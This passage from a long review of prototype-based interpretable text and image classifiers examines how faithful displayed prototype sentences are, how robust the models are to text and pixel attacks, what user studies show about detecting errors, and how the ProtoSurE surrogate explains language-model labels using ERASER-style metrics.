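ProSeNet and ProtoPNet replace prototypes with real examples, but training continues afterwards, so their final accuracy reflects both the replacement and how the model adapted to it.

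Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, come closer to testing distance. They report the average and spread of the distances between prototypes and training texts, but after a transformation and without singling out the nearest text. They also varied the weight of a loss term that pulls each prototype towards its nearest training text, setting it to 0, 0.9 and 10. This made no noticeable difference to the models' robustness to altered texts. A designer could therefore try a large weight without expecting to lose robustness, although the experiment doesn't show how much closer the prototypes came to training texts.

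### Which resemblance counts?

An encoder combines a sentence's subject, judgement, wording and style in one vector, so a similarity score doesn't show which of these features two sentences share. Negation is a hard case because sentences such as "The bed was comfortable" and "The bed was not comfortable" have the same subject and differ by only one word, but should count towards opposite classes. Wei and colleagues compared five encoders but measured only agreement with the language models, so their comparison doesn't show whether any of the encoders separates such sentences.

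A designer can use a contrast test to check whether a displayed sentence shows what the prototype responds to. The designer writes a version of the sentence with the opposite judgement and measures the similarity of both versions to the prototype. Suppose the encoder places "Filthy bathroom" at 28 degrees. Its similarity to the room prototype, at 25 degrees, is then 0.999, compared with 0.996 for the displayed sentence, "Very clean bathroom". The displayed sentence passes the distance test even though the complaint is closer to the prototype. A version that keeps the judgement and changes the subject, such as "Very clean lobby", would show how much the similarity depends on the subject.

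Showing several neighbours is a simpler remedy, and it often works in image models. Chen and colleagues searched the whole dataset for the patches nearest to ProtoPNet's prototypes and found that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same thing. One prototype's neighbours were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another's were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers.

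Text neighbours can have much less in common. Sourati and colleagues show two training texts for each of three prototypes in a model that sorts encyclopedia entries into nine classes. One prototype's texts describe a US Marine Corps air station in Okinawa and a Turkish seaside resort. Another's describe a Russian footballer and a fictional television character. A reader who saw only the air station text might think the first prototype was about the military, but the pair suggests that it stands for places in general.

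Sourati and colleagues conclude that their prototypes mostly reflect the class labels. This may be because they trained the last layer of the encoder to predict those labels. A frozen encoder isn't trained on the labels, so neighbouring sentences are more likely to share a subject. Both outcomes have drawbacks for the reader. A prototype that responds to the subject of a review may not reflect the guest's opinion. A prototype that stands for a whole class explains that an entry is about a place because it resembles other entries about places.

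### Who named the prototypes?

The prototype names "Cleanliness", "Service" and "Breakfast" in ProtoSurE's figures are summaries, not training sentences. Wei and colleagues describe a method that links each prototype to its nearest training sentence but has no step for naming prototypes. They don't say whether a person or a language model wrote the names, or which sentences the writer had seen.

The names also change between the preprint's three case studies, all of which concern hotel reviews:

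| Prototype | One description | Another description |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Staff friendliness | Staff issues |
| 6 | Building and style | Room quality |
| 9 | Future visit intentions | Breakfast quality |

The case studies may come from different trained models, in which case the numbers don't refer to the same prototypes. Prototype 4 suggests this, because Wei and colleagues count it as positive in a favourable review and negative in an unfavourable one, with a high similarity in both. In a single model with a linear final layer, the class weights are the same for every review, so praise and complaints that both resemble prototype 4 would push the prediction in the same direction.

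If the case studies do come from one model, someone or something has fitted the names to the review under discussion, so the names can't be trusted as descriptions of the prototypes. Even if they don't, a short name leaves out the evidence a reader would need to question it. The name "staff friendliness" implies that the prototype responds to praise of staff, but a list of its nearest sentences would show whether complaints about staff appear there too. A designer who wants names could print them above those sentences and state who or what wrote them.

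### Spans, words and weighted coordinates

ProtoLens matches prototypes with short spans of the input text. In the sentence about cold pastries and excellent coffee, it could show that the prototype matched the words about coffee. The reader would still not know whether those words matched because they concern breakfast or because they contain praise. The training sentences it displays are also whole sentences rather than spans.

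The word-deletion test in *This Reads Like That* helps show which words in the prototype's sentence affect the match. If deleting "clean" from "Very clean bathroom" barely changes the similarity and deleting "bathroom" changes it a great deal, the match is about bathrooms. The test can also show that a match is insensitive to negation, if deleting "not" leaves the similarity almost unchanged. But deletion produces fragments unlike the encoder's usual input, and the effect of deleting one word can depend on the others. If two words express the same judgement, deleting either one may have little effect even though the judgement matters.

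Fanconi and colleagues also change the similarity measure by learning a weight for each coordinate of the embedding. For example, a made-up encoder with two coordinates, one for subject and one for judgement, might place a sentence about a clean bathroom at (0.9, 0.436) and one about a filthy bathroom at (0.9, −0.436). Their cosine similarity is 0.62, but it falls to 0.03 if the judgement coordinate counts four times as much as the subject coordinate.

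Real coordinates seldom have such clear meanings, so a reader would learn very little from a list of several hundred weights. Weighting can make the model respond to differences that matter for the task, but readers still need sentences or highlighted words to see what those differences are.

### Does the match survive small changes to the text?

If a displayed sentence describes a prototype well, an input that matches the prototype should still match it after being reworded without a change in meaning. Sourati and colleagues tested a related property, whether the predicted class stays the same after such changes. They tested three encoders on film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries, using five automated attacks that misspell or replace words until the classifier makes a mistake. For comparison, they also trained the same encoders with an ordinary classification layer.

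The attacks succeeded less often against the prototype models in all 45 combinations of dataset, encoder and attack. For instance, with the BART encoder on encyclopedia entries, an attack that substitutes synonyms succeeded 71.9% of the time against the ordinary model and 45.5% against the prototype model.

These results make the prototype models look somewhat better than they are, because Sourati and colleagues chose the most robust settings for each one from 270 combinations of five numbers of prototypes, two distance measures, and three weights for each of three loss terms. They also tested the models on altered texts that had already fooled other classifiers. On these texts, the prototype models were more accurate than the ordinary ones in 93.7% of comparisons with the best settings, but in only 31.2% when the researchers averaged over all settings. Adding altered texts to an ordinary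 model's training data also worked better than prototypes in 71.2% of comparisons.

Using only two prototypes reduced robustness, and so did pulling the training texts very tightly around their nearest prototypes. Tight clusters can make the displayed text more typical of its group, so readability and robustness may conflict here.

None of these figures measures whether the explanation stays the same. Sourati and colleagues address that by listing, for three encyclopedia entries, the two prototypes that mattered most before and after the attack.

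| Change to the entry | Main prototypes before | Main prototypes after | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diocese" becomes "Bishop" | 1 and 14 | 1 and 14 | Place, correct |
| "Professor emerita" becomes "poet and scholar" | 2 and 8 | 2 and 7 | Agent, correct |
| "Saint" becomes "street" | 2 and 8 | 1 and 14 | Place, wrong |

Sourati and colleagues attribute both correct predictions to unchanged prototypes, but their own table shows that prototype 7 replaced prototype 8 for the professor. The nearest training texts of prototype 7 belong to the class of creative works, not to "Agent", the class that includes people, so part of the explanation changed while the prediction stayed the same. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens.

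The third entry also shows why a similarity score can't prove that two texts mean the same thing. To check that the attacks had preserved meaning, Sourati and colleagues embedded the original and altered texts with a separate encoder from OpenAI and found an average similarity of 0.97. But one of the changes in their experiment turned a saint into a street, which alters the meaning for any reader. They don't report the score for that pair. They also don't report scores for unrelated texts, which would show how high 0.97 is for this encoder.

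A text's nearest prototype could also change even at a similarity of 0.97, which corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees. If the classifier's own encoder moved a text that far, its angle to each prototype could change by up to 14 degrees. The nearest prototype would be certain to stay nearest only if it had been more than 28 degrees closer than the second nearest.

A fuller test would record how often the most influential prototype changes, and would separate cases where the prediction stays the same from cases where it changes. It would use only text edits that people had confirmed to be harmless. Otherwise, a classifier that correctly distinguishes "saint" from "street" would count as unstable.

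### Criticism from image classifiers

Projection doesn't solve this problem, as *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed for ProtoPNet. Each ProtoPNet prototype is the vector of a real image patch, so there is no distance between the prototype and the displayed example. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the explanation still works only if the patches with similar vectors are the ones people see as similar. They looked for patches that look alike but have dissimilar vectors, and for patches that look different but have similar vectors.

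To produce patches that the network scores as similar but people don't see as similar, researchers took photographs of birds that ProtoPNet classified correctly and altered the pixels slightly, by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, so that a prototype would match a different part of the picture. In one example, a prototype showing a bird's head came to match another bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The predicted species stayed the same, so a user could not have noticed the change from the label.

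In a test on 200 correctly classified photographs, at least one of a photograph's five strongest prototypes could be relocated in 99.5% of cases with one image encoder and 93.0% with another. The rate for a single prototype may be lower. Training on deliberately altered images reduced the two success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

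Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image, to produce patches that look alike to people but that the network processes differently. They compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 uncompressed. The resulting models were 80% to 82% accurate when test photographs were compressed for the same species as in training, and 45% to 50% accurate when no test photographs were compressed.

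The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the entire drop in accuracy came from the species with compressed training images. If accuracy was initially about the same for both groups, it fell to between 9% and 18% for those species. The networks had largely learned to recognise compression, but the explanations showed matching parts of birds. Randomly compressing photographs of all species during training restored accuracy on uncompressed images to about 76% to 78% and made the similarities steadier, though not completely stable.

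The pixel experiment carries over to text only in part. A reader can see a misspelling or a substituted word, but not the changes to the pixels. Sourati and colleagues also used attacks designed to change the label, while Hoffmann and colleagues changed the explanation and kept the label. An equivalent test for text would search for harmless rewordings that keep the prediction but change the prototype.

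A closer counterpart to the compression experiment would arise if most of a company's negative reviews came from one website. A classifier might then learn that site's formatting or phrasing. The nearest training sentence would also come from that site, and a reader would probably attribute the match to the sentence's content. Text prototypes can follow a source this closely, as in Han and colleagues' detector, where several prototypes drew nearly all their texts from a single source. Listing the source of each prototype's nearest neighbours would help reveal the problem.

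### A prototype that counts towards the other class

A displayed example can also describe a prototype's position accurately and still mislead the reader about its role. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks: Can a 1 Look Like a 0?* (2025) gives an example in which the task was to distinguish handwritten zeros from all other digits. The researchers trained a network with four successive layers of prototypes, copied the four prototypes of its last layer into a simpler network, and trained the rest of that network around them. It was 99.83% accurate.

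A decoder turned one of the four prototypes into a clear picture of a zero, and the twelve test images nearest to it were all zeros. But when the researchers converted the prototype's class weights into percentages, 66% went to "others" and only 34% to "zero". The network still classified the twelve images correctly.

The final layer multiplies each class weight by the squared distance from the image to the prototype. If an image lies exactly on the prototype, that distance is zero, so this prototype adds nothing to either class and the other three prototypes determine the result. Moving away from the prototype favours "zero", though a person looking at the picture would expect the opposite. Showing more neighbours wouldn't correct that expectation, since they are all zeros.

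The same study introduces a score for how strongly the prototypes favour particular classes, from 0 (no preference) to 1 (each prototype favours only one class). This score can't detect the contradiction either, because a prototype split 66 to 34 between two classes scores about 0.08 whichever class it favours.

Text classifiers with unrestricted class weights, such as ProtoSurE, could have the same problem. The prototype shown as "Very clean bathroom" might have a larger weight for "negative" than for "positive" because it corrects for other prototypes that respond too strongly to bathrooms. Printing every class weight next to the sentence reveals this. ProSeNet doesn't allow negative weights, so a prototype can't count as evidence against a class, but it could still add more to the unexpected class than to the expected one. The study covers one prototype in one small model, so it shows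 that the contradiction can occur but not how often.

It also found that the simpler network did about as well on all ten digits with fixed random vectors as prototypes as it did with learned ones. The random prototypes still decoded to sharp pictures of digits, because the encoder and decoder had adapted to them during training. A clear example close to a prototype is therefore not evidence that the prototype's position was learned from the data. In a text model with a trainable encoder, training could likewise place sentences near an arbitrary point.

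### Prototypes that people can look at directly

*ProtoSemImage* is meant to remove the need for a nearest sentence by making the prototype itself visible. The model converts each word into four numbers, displayed as the colour of one pixel. Hue stands for topic, saturation for sentiment and brightness for emphasis. Each sentence becomes a row of pixels, with extra rows between sentences to mark changes in topic or tone. Each class has two prototype images in the same format, and the model aligns a document's rows with theirs to find the best match. Another component translates the pixels back into likely words.

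The main test used product reviews in ten classes, one for each combination of five product categories and two sentiments. Over three training runs, image prototypes averaged 35.4% accuracy and vector prototypes in an otherwise identical model averaged 27.8%. Image prototypes scored higher in every run, by 4.3 to 11.8 percentage points. In the paper's main comparison, the gap was only 2.4 points (41.5% against 39.1%), so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

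Both versions did worse than simpler alternatives. An ordinary classification layer on the same colour representation reached 62.1%, which is 20.6 points higher than matching documents with prototype images. Training used only 10,000 documents and six passes through them, because aligning the rows takes a lot of computation. Longer training might narrow the gap, but the paper doesn't test this.

An image can preserve the order of sentences, while averaging their vectors discards it. On documents built so that only sentence order determines the class, image prototypes reached 83.7% accuracy and vector prototypes 74.4%. Shuffling the sentences in the test documents reduced the image model's accuracy to 40.7%. On the product reviews, shuffling changed its accuracy by only 0.3 points, so representing order made little difference there.

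Displaying the whole prototype removes the distance between the prototype and its example, but people and the model may still differ in what they find similar. A neural network converts the document image and the prototype image into features, and the classifier compares those features rather than the colours a reader sees. ProtoPNet also compares features, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that its matches could differ from human judgement. The paper includes no study with readers, who would have to learn what the colours mean before they could check a match, whereas they can judge a match to a sentence such as "Very clean bathroom" at a glance.

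## Do people understand these explanations and decide better with them?

A designer can measure how far a displayed sentence lies from its prototype, but testing whether the sentence helps readers requires participants. Researchers have given them quite different tasks. Suppose a classifier labels a review "positive" because it resembles "Very clean bathroom".

| What the study measures | What participants do |
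|---|---|
| Preference | Say whether they like the explanation or find it easy to use |
| Similarity | Judge how closely the review resembles "Very clean bathroom" |
| Prediction of the output | Guess from the explanation which label the classifier chose |
| Error detection | Decide whether the label "positive" is wrong |
| Task accuracy | Decide for themselves whether the review is positive |

Someone can do well on the first three and still accept every mistake the classifier makes. If the review reads "The bathroom was very clean once we had scrubbed it ourselves", a participant may well rate the two sentences as similar and correctly guess that the classifier chose "positive", even though that label is wrong.

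### Picking the matching sentence

Hong and colleagues surveyed 111 people to compare ProtoryNet with ProSeNet. The 69 technical participants had at least a master's degree and knew recurrent networks well. The other 42 described themselves as non-technical and came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

In the first task, participants chose the most suitable prototype for a piece of text from a Yelp review. They answered ten questions for each model, choosing from the model's own choice, two random prototypes and "None of the above". Both technical and non-technical participants agreed with ProtoryNet significantly more often than with ProSeNet, with no significant difference between the two groups. Participants, especially the technical ones, also rated the choice as easier with ProtoryNet.

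These results suggest that single sentences are easier to match than whole reviews. But a random prototype is often about a different topic, so participants could have answered many questions correctly from the topic alone.

Ming and colleagues had earlier given Mechanical Turk workers a similar task for ProSeNet, asking which of three prototypes was closest in sentiment to a short review. They used 70 questions, with about 12 valid responses each, and counted the most popular option as correct. ProSeNet's choice was correct for 61.8% of questions, compared with 66.7% for the average participant. They discarded participants who agreed with the majority less than half the time, which slightly inflated the second figure.

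The model's choice can be reasonable even when it differs from the participants' vote. In the sample question, all three options are enthusiastic reviews. Two of them, like the target review, praise both the food and the people or service, so participants could reasonably have picked either.

### Finding the cause of a known error

Hong and colleagues also taught each participant how one of the two models works, then showed them three reviews it had misclassified and asked them to find the prototype responsible. Both groups were more accurate with ProtoryNet, but the difference was significant only for the technical group. The researchers had agreed on the correct answers among themselves, and the survey responses later matched them.

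The sample questions suggest that ProtoryNet's version was easier for reasons unrelated to the prototype sentences. In one, a customer complains about a car repair, and the model wrongly predicts "positive". ProtoryNet's three prototypes have sentiment scores of 0.005, 0.198 and 0.683, where 1 is most positive. The prototype responsible for the error is "but eh", the only one scoring above 0.5, so a participant could identify it from the scores without reading any of the prototypes.

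The ProSeNet version explains the same error with three long reviews, of a supermarket, a coffee shop and a plate of fried chicken. The chicken review is full of praise but counts as "negative". Multiplying similarities by weights, as the survey had taught participants to do, gives 0.57 for "positive" and 0.86 for "negative", but the model predicted "positive". Either prototypes left out of the question changed the result, or the labels contain a mistake. Either way, a participant would struggle to find the cause from the question alone.

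Participants also knew from the start that each prediction was wrong. The task therefore measures whether people can locate the cause of an error, a skill that is useful for repairing a model. It doesn't test whether they can notice the error, which most users have to do first.

### Recognising propaganda

Das and colleagues tested whether ProtoTEx helps non-experts decide if a sentence from a news article contains propaganda. They collected 540 responses on 20 sentences, half of which the model had misclassified. To discourage blind trust, they told participants that the model was wrong half the time. Each explanation showed five training sentences, one for each of the prototypes that most influenced the prediction.

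They then selected responses to simulate models of different accuracy. For example, they simulated a model that is always wrong by using only the responses to misclassified sentences.

| What participants saw besides the sentence | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 59% |
| Five random training sentences | – | 44% |
| Explanation | 0% | 38% |
| Explanation and predicted label | 0% | 26% |
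| Explanation and predicted label | 75% | 67% |
| Explanation and predicted label | 100% | 84% |

When the model was right half the time, participants who saw explanations did better than those who saw random sentences but worse than those who saw nothing extra. Random sentences lowered accuracy by 15 points, so doing better than them doesn't show that an explanation is better than none.

The table also allows a rough estimate of when a person and model together do better than either alone. If participants' accuracy rises in a straight line from 26% when the model is always wrong to 84% when it is always right, they beat the unaided 59% once the model is right more than about 57% of the time. Once it is right more than about 62% of the time, they would do better still by accepting every label. At 75%, the model alone is about 5.5 points more accurate than the people using it. The combination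 therefore beats both the person and the model only when the model's accuracy is between about 57% and 62%.

No group saw the predicted label without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the 84% is due to the training sentences. The fall to 26% is also hard to interpret, because the 59% appears to be an average over all 20 sentences, and the ones the model misclassified may have been harder for people too.

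In a second task, participants saw five training sentences and guessed the model's label. They were right 50.0% of the time when the sentences came from ProtoTEx and 43.3% of the time when they were chosen at random. Das and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people predict what the model will do.

But participants could answer that they had no idea, and did so 8% of the time with ProtoTEx's sentences and 23.3% with random ones. When they guessed, they were right about 54% of the time with ProtoTEx's sentences and 56% with random ones. ProtoTEx's sentences made people more willing to guess, but did not make their guesses more accurate.

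*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) summarises two other studies involving text, which had mixed results. In one, participants classified tables and texts, and prototypes gave them "strong and accurate signals of prediction unreliability" compared with feature-based explanations. In the other, which included text classification with highlighted keywords, explanations improved people's accuracy when the system was right and reduced it when the system was wrong.

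Both findings can be true because some errors are easier to notice than others. A reader has good reason to doubt the label when the displayed sentence has nothing to do with the input. But when the sentence closely resembles the input, as "Very clean bathroom" resembles the complaint about scrubbing, the explanation makes the wrong label more convincing.

### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

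A test of whether people notice a classifier's errors has to include both correct and incorrect predictions and compare how people respond to each. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) did this for image classifiers, including the bird classifier ProtoPNet. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. The workers saw no species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

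In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the incorrect ones. A study that used only correct predictions would have found the explanations convincing but missed that participants also believed more than half of the incorrect predictions.

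A gap of 20 points helps little. Suppose a two-class text classifier labels 1,000 reviews, 800 of them correctly, and a reader judges its explanations as well as these participants judged ProtoPNet's.

| | Reader accepts the label | Reader rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| 800 correct labels | 586 | 214 |
| 200 incorrect labels | 107 | 93 |

The reader rejects 307 labels, of which 214 (70%) are correct. Reversing every rejected label would leave about 680 correctly labelled reviews instead of 800. Still, 30% of the rejected labels are wrong, compared with 15% of the accepted ones. A company could therefore use the reader's judgements to choose which reviews to check again, but not to overrule the classifier.

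The distinction task makes it harder for participants to just agree with the model. They saw four possible predictions for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. When ProtoPNet's prediction was right, they succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues did not run this task on ProtoPNet's errors. With Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the important parts of an image, participants succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong.

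They also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the part of the photograph it was matched with. The ratings were not significantly related to ProtoPNet's own scores, and the correlations were negative in both tasks (−0.25 and −0.52). Hoffmann and colleagues had exposed the same gap between human and model similarity by altering images, but here it appeared with ordinary photographs.

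Asking participants only about their preferences or their own understanding would have missed most of the problem. They still liked having explanations. Across all the methods, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. They rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores.

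*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes this study design because people give unreliable answers when they rate vague concepts on a fine scale. It also notes that participants saw the prototypes sorted by class and without their similarity scores, although ProtoPNet uses those scores to make its predictions. Kim and colleagues removed such details because pilot studies showed that the full explanation was too complex. Even so, the ProtoPNet studies took an average of 13.6 minutes, about twice as long as those on Grad-CAM. The results therefore apply to a simplified explanation, and people might do better or worse if they saw the scores.

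More recent work on images still relies partly on ratings. In *ProDG* (2026), participants rated the similarity between generated prototypes and an image from 1 to 5. They also chose between an explanation based on the classes the model had activated most strongly and one based on random classes. Choosing the first shows that the explanation is related to the image. But a wrong class can also look much more like the image than a random one, so the choice doesn't test whether people notice errors.

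### Letting people edit the prototypes

A reader who spots a poor prototype can remove or replace it if the model allows editing. Ming and colleagues tested this by revising ProSeNet after their first round of questions. Wherever the model's choice had lost the vote, they looked at the prototype and its neighbours. They deleted the prototype if its neighbours expressed inconsistent sentiments, and replaced it with one of the neighbours if those agreed but the prototype's own text was misleading.

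They replaced 13 prototypes and deleted 5, out of about 80 that noticeably influenced predictions. After further training, test accuracy was 0.1 points higher. In a second round with new responses, the model's choice matched the vote on 68.2% of questions, up from 61.8%, while the average participant scored 69.8%.

The stable accuracy is evidence that a designer can revise almost a quarter of the prototypes without harming the classifier. The improvement in matching is less certain. It amounts to four or five questions out of at most 70 per round, and the paper doesn't specify whether the rounds used the same questions. If they used different ones, a difference that size could easily arise by chance. If they used the same ones, the researchers had already repaired the prototypes that failed on them, so the model would probably do less well on new questions.

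The researchers, who knew the model well, edited the prototypes themselves, and the participants only voted. Because accuracy hardly changed, the experiment shows that editing can make explanations more natural, but not that users can correct a classifier's mistakes this way.

*Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) gives users similar control over a classifier called Proto-Trex. Users who are sure of their judgement can remove a prototype, add one or replace one with a sentence of their own. In the main example, a reviewer writes that staff are available but have limited knowledge. The original explanation is a complaint about staff who treat customers as a nuisance, and after editing it becomes "They offer a bad service."

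The new sentence is shorter and no longer accuses the staff of rudeness, which the reviewer never mentioned. But it fits because it is general enough to fit almost any complaint about service. A user who edits prototypes until they sound right could end up with explanations that people accept without learning anything from them. Friedrich and colleagues say that measuring interpretability is not their focus, and they cite earlier research on interactive learning for the claim that such feedback increases trust.

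### How to compare fixed and refined prototypes

None of these studies showed participants both fixed and refined prototypes from the same model. The ProSeNet experiment comes closest because its two rounds compare one model before and after a change to its prototypes, but the researchers chose that change by hand. Wei and colleagues compared the two kinds of prototype in ProtoSurE but measured only agreement.

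Wei and Zhu call ProtoLens's explanations "more intuitive and user-friendly" but support this with examples rather than a user study. One of the sentences they give for prototypes learned from Amazon product reviews is "The decor is beautiful and the ambiance is great", which sounds like a restaurant review. A study that asked participants to match the sentence to a product would probably have exposed this mismatch.

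To compare fixed and refined prototypes directly, the designer would train two classifiers with the same frozen encoder and initial cluster centres, keeping the prototypes fixed at those centres in one and refining them in the other. The designer would then label each prototype with its nearest training sentence. Because the sentence embeddings are identical, any difference between the explanations would come from the prototypes and the class weights trained with them.

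Participants would then judge reviews that both classifiers assign to the same class, with half of the reviews misclassified. If the labels differed, participants could judge the label instead of the explanation. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) uses the same precaution in a task where people see the words that two models relied on and decide which model is more reasonable.

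One group would see explanations from the fixed prototypes, another would see explanations from the refined prototypes, and a third would see only the predicted label, a control that the ProtoTEx study lacked. The main measures would be the share of wrong labels each group rejects and the share of correct labels it accepts. A second set of reviews, including those on which the classifiers disagree, would show whether any gain in accuracy from refinement outweighs a loss in readability.

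Such a study would need more people than most of those described here. In Kim and colleagues' agreement task, the share of ProtoPNet's errors that each participant rejected varied with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. If readers of text vary as much, the study would need about 200 people per group, or 600 across three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups.

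## Can prototype sentences explain the decisions of a separate language model?

ProtoSurE often correctly predicts the label a language model will give a text, and it can suggest which sentences that label depends on. But the published tests don't show that the language model compares those sentences with anything like ProtoSurE's prototypes.

### Learning from the language model's answers

Wei and colleagues posted the preprint in May 2025 and published the final version at AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference. They first have a language model classify a set of texts. For a hotel review, the prompt asks for only A (positive) or B (negative). ProtoSurE then learns to give the same answers through a form of distillation, in which a simpler model trains on the outputs of a larger one. ProtoSurE doesn't need the dataset's own labels. If the language model mistakes a sarcastic complaint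 for praise, ProtoSurE should learn to make the same mistake.

The ProtoSurE surrogate scores each sentence separately and adds up the scores, so it can't represent how one sentence changes the meaning of another. For example, a language model reads "Friends had promised us an excellent breakfast. They were wrong." as a whole and can recognise a complaint, but the surrogate may still count the promise as praise.

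### Using the language model's attributions

ProtoSurE also uses token attributions, numbers that estimate how much each token influenced the language model's label. Wei and colleagues get them from a relevancy map, which traces gradients back through the language model's attention layers. They divide each token's attribution by the total for its sentence, so the resulting values r̂ add up to 1 in every sentence. These values then enter the self-attention step:

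A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + r̂)

C = AV

Q, K and V are matrices that the surrogate derives from the encoder's token vectors, and d is the number of coordinates in each vector. Softmax turns each row of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Each row of C is a contextual token vector cⱼ, which combines information from all the tokens in the sentence. Adding r̂ gives more weight to the tokens that influenced the language model.

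The surrogate then pools these vectors into one sentence embedding h:

h = Σⱼ αⱼcⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(āⱼ) / Σₘ exp(āₘ)

Here āⱼ is the average attention that token j receives from all the tokens in its sentence.

Suppose the three tokens in "Very clean bathroom" have normalised attributions of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the attention scores QKᵀ are all equal. Without the attributions, each token would supply a third of the sentence embedding. With them, "Very" supplies 25%, "clean" 46% and "bathroom" 28%. The effect is limited because the normalised attributions lie between 0 and 1 if none is negative, so they can change the ratio between two tokens' attention weights by a factor of at most e, about 2.7.

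Normalising attributions within each sentence also removes information about which sentences mattered, because the attributions add up to 1 both for a sentence that decided the language model's label and for one that had no effect on it. The surrogate has to learn this difference from the labels.

Attributions raised average agreement by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, depending on the language model. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement rose from 91.1% to 91.9%. These gains are smaller than a discrepancy between two tables in the same paper, which give the complete model's agreement on consumer complaints as 83.2% and 86.2%. The test measures only agreement, not whether attributions make the surrogate's ranking of sentences more faithful.

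### How much agreement is impressive?

Across four language models and four datasets, ProtoSurE predicts the same label as the language model for 89.6% of texts. Agreement is 98.4% for Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews but only 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on encyclopedia entries. In the second case, nearly three in ten explanations support a different label from the language model's.

On some datasets, the surrogate needs few examples. On hotel reviews, it reached 96.5% agreement with Llama-3.1-8B when trained on 128 texts and 98.4% when trained on 1,024. The preprint reports 95.0% for the same test with 128 texts. The preprint also reports that additional examples helped more on consumer complaints.

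Learning quickly is useful, but it may mean that the surrogate has learned the task rather than anything particular to the language model. Suppose the language model is right about 95% of reviews, and a separate classifier that has never seen its answers is also right about 95%. If their errors are independent, they agree on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of reviews. In practice, two classifiers often fail on the same difficult texts, so agreement could be higher. A sample of 128 reviews would include only about six of the language model's mistakes, which is very little from which to learn its peculiarities.

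A designer could test this by measuring agreement only on texts that the language model misclassifies. The designer could also train the same surrogate on the dataset's labels and see how often it still agrees with the language model. Wei and colleagues report neither comparison.

The remaining disagreements may also be important even if there are few of them. *Faithful to What?* (2025) used linear models as surrogates for neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the data less accurately than the network did, and sometimes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogates had not captured the structure that made the network more accurate. Text classification is a different task, but a surrogate that adds up sentence scores could similarly match a language model on easy reviews and fail to reproduce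 how it handles irony and context.

### Testing an explanation by removing sentences

Wei and colleagues therefore also test whether ProtoSurE identifies the sentences that affect the language model's output. Two of their measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets and tests for explanations of text models. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence in its original label falls when the important parts of the text are removed. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those parts remain.

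Suppose a language model gives a three-sentence review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The explanation ranks the sentence about the room as most important, then the one about the staff, then the one about breakfast. The tester gives the language model shortened versions of the review:

| Sentences in the text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Room, staff, breakfast | 0.90 |
| Staff, breakfast | 0.60 |
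| Breakfast | 0.40 |
| None | 0.50 |
| Room | 0.80 |
| Room, staff | 0.88 |

The scores are then as follows:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Average fall after removing the top 0, 1, 2 and 3 sentences | (0 + 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.30 | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Average fall when keeping only the top 0, 1, 2 and 3 sentences | (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 0) / 4 = 0.13 | Lower |
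| Decision flip fraction | Share of sentences removed, in order of importance, before the label changes | 2 / 3 = 0.67 | Lower |
| Decision flip with the top sentence | Whether removing the top sentence changes the label | No, so 0 | Higher |

The preprint's formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency subtract these averages from 1. With that formula, comprehensiveness could never be negative, but some of the reported values are, so the tables seem to show the averages without the subtraction.

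Two more measures are rank correlations. Deletion correlation compares a sentence's importance in the explanation with the fall in confidence when the tester removes that sentence alone. Insertion correlation measures whether confidence rises as the tester adds sentences back, from least to most important.

A score also needs a baseline, because even a poor ranking can score above zero. In the example, reversing the ranking still gives a comprehensiveness of 0.13, mostly because removing the whole review lowers the model's confidence regardless of the order. DeYoung and colleagues therefore include random rankings. On film reviews, the best of three explanation methods had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, and a random ranking had 0.058. Wei and colleagues' tables have no random ranking, so they show which method does best but not how much better it is than chance.

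### ProtoSurE against four other methods

Wei and colleagues compare ProtoSurE with four methods that assign a score to each token:

- SHAP estimates a token's average effect when it is added to different combinations of the other tokens.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- Occlusion replaces one token at a time and records how the output changes.
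- DeepLIFT compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a blank input.

The token scores in each sentence are averaged so that every method ranks sentences. The published table covers three language models and four datasets, so it has twelve cells per measure.

| Measure | ProtoSurE's average | Best average among the other methods | Cells in which ProtoSurE is best |
|---|---|---|---|
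| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.175 | 0.138 | 12 of 12 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.151 | 8 of 12 |
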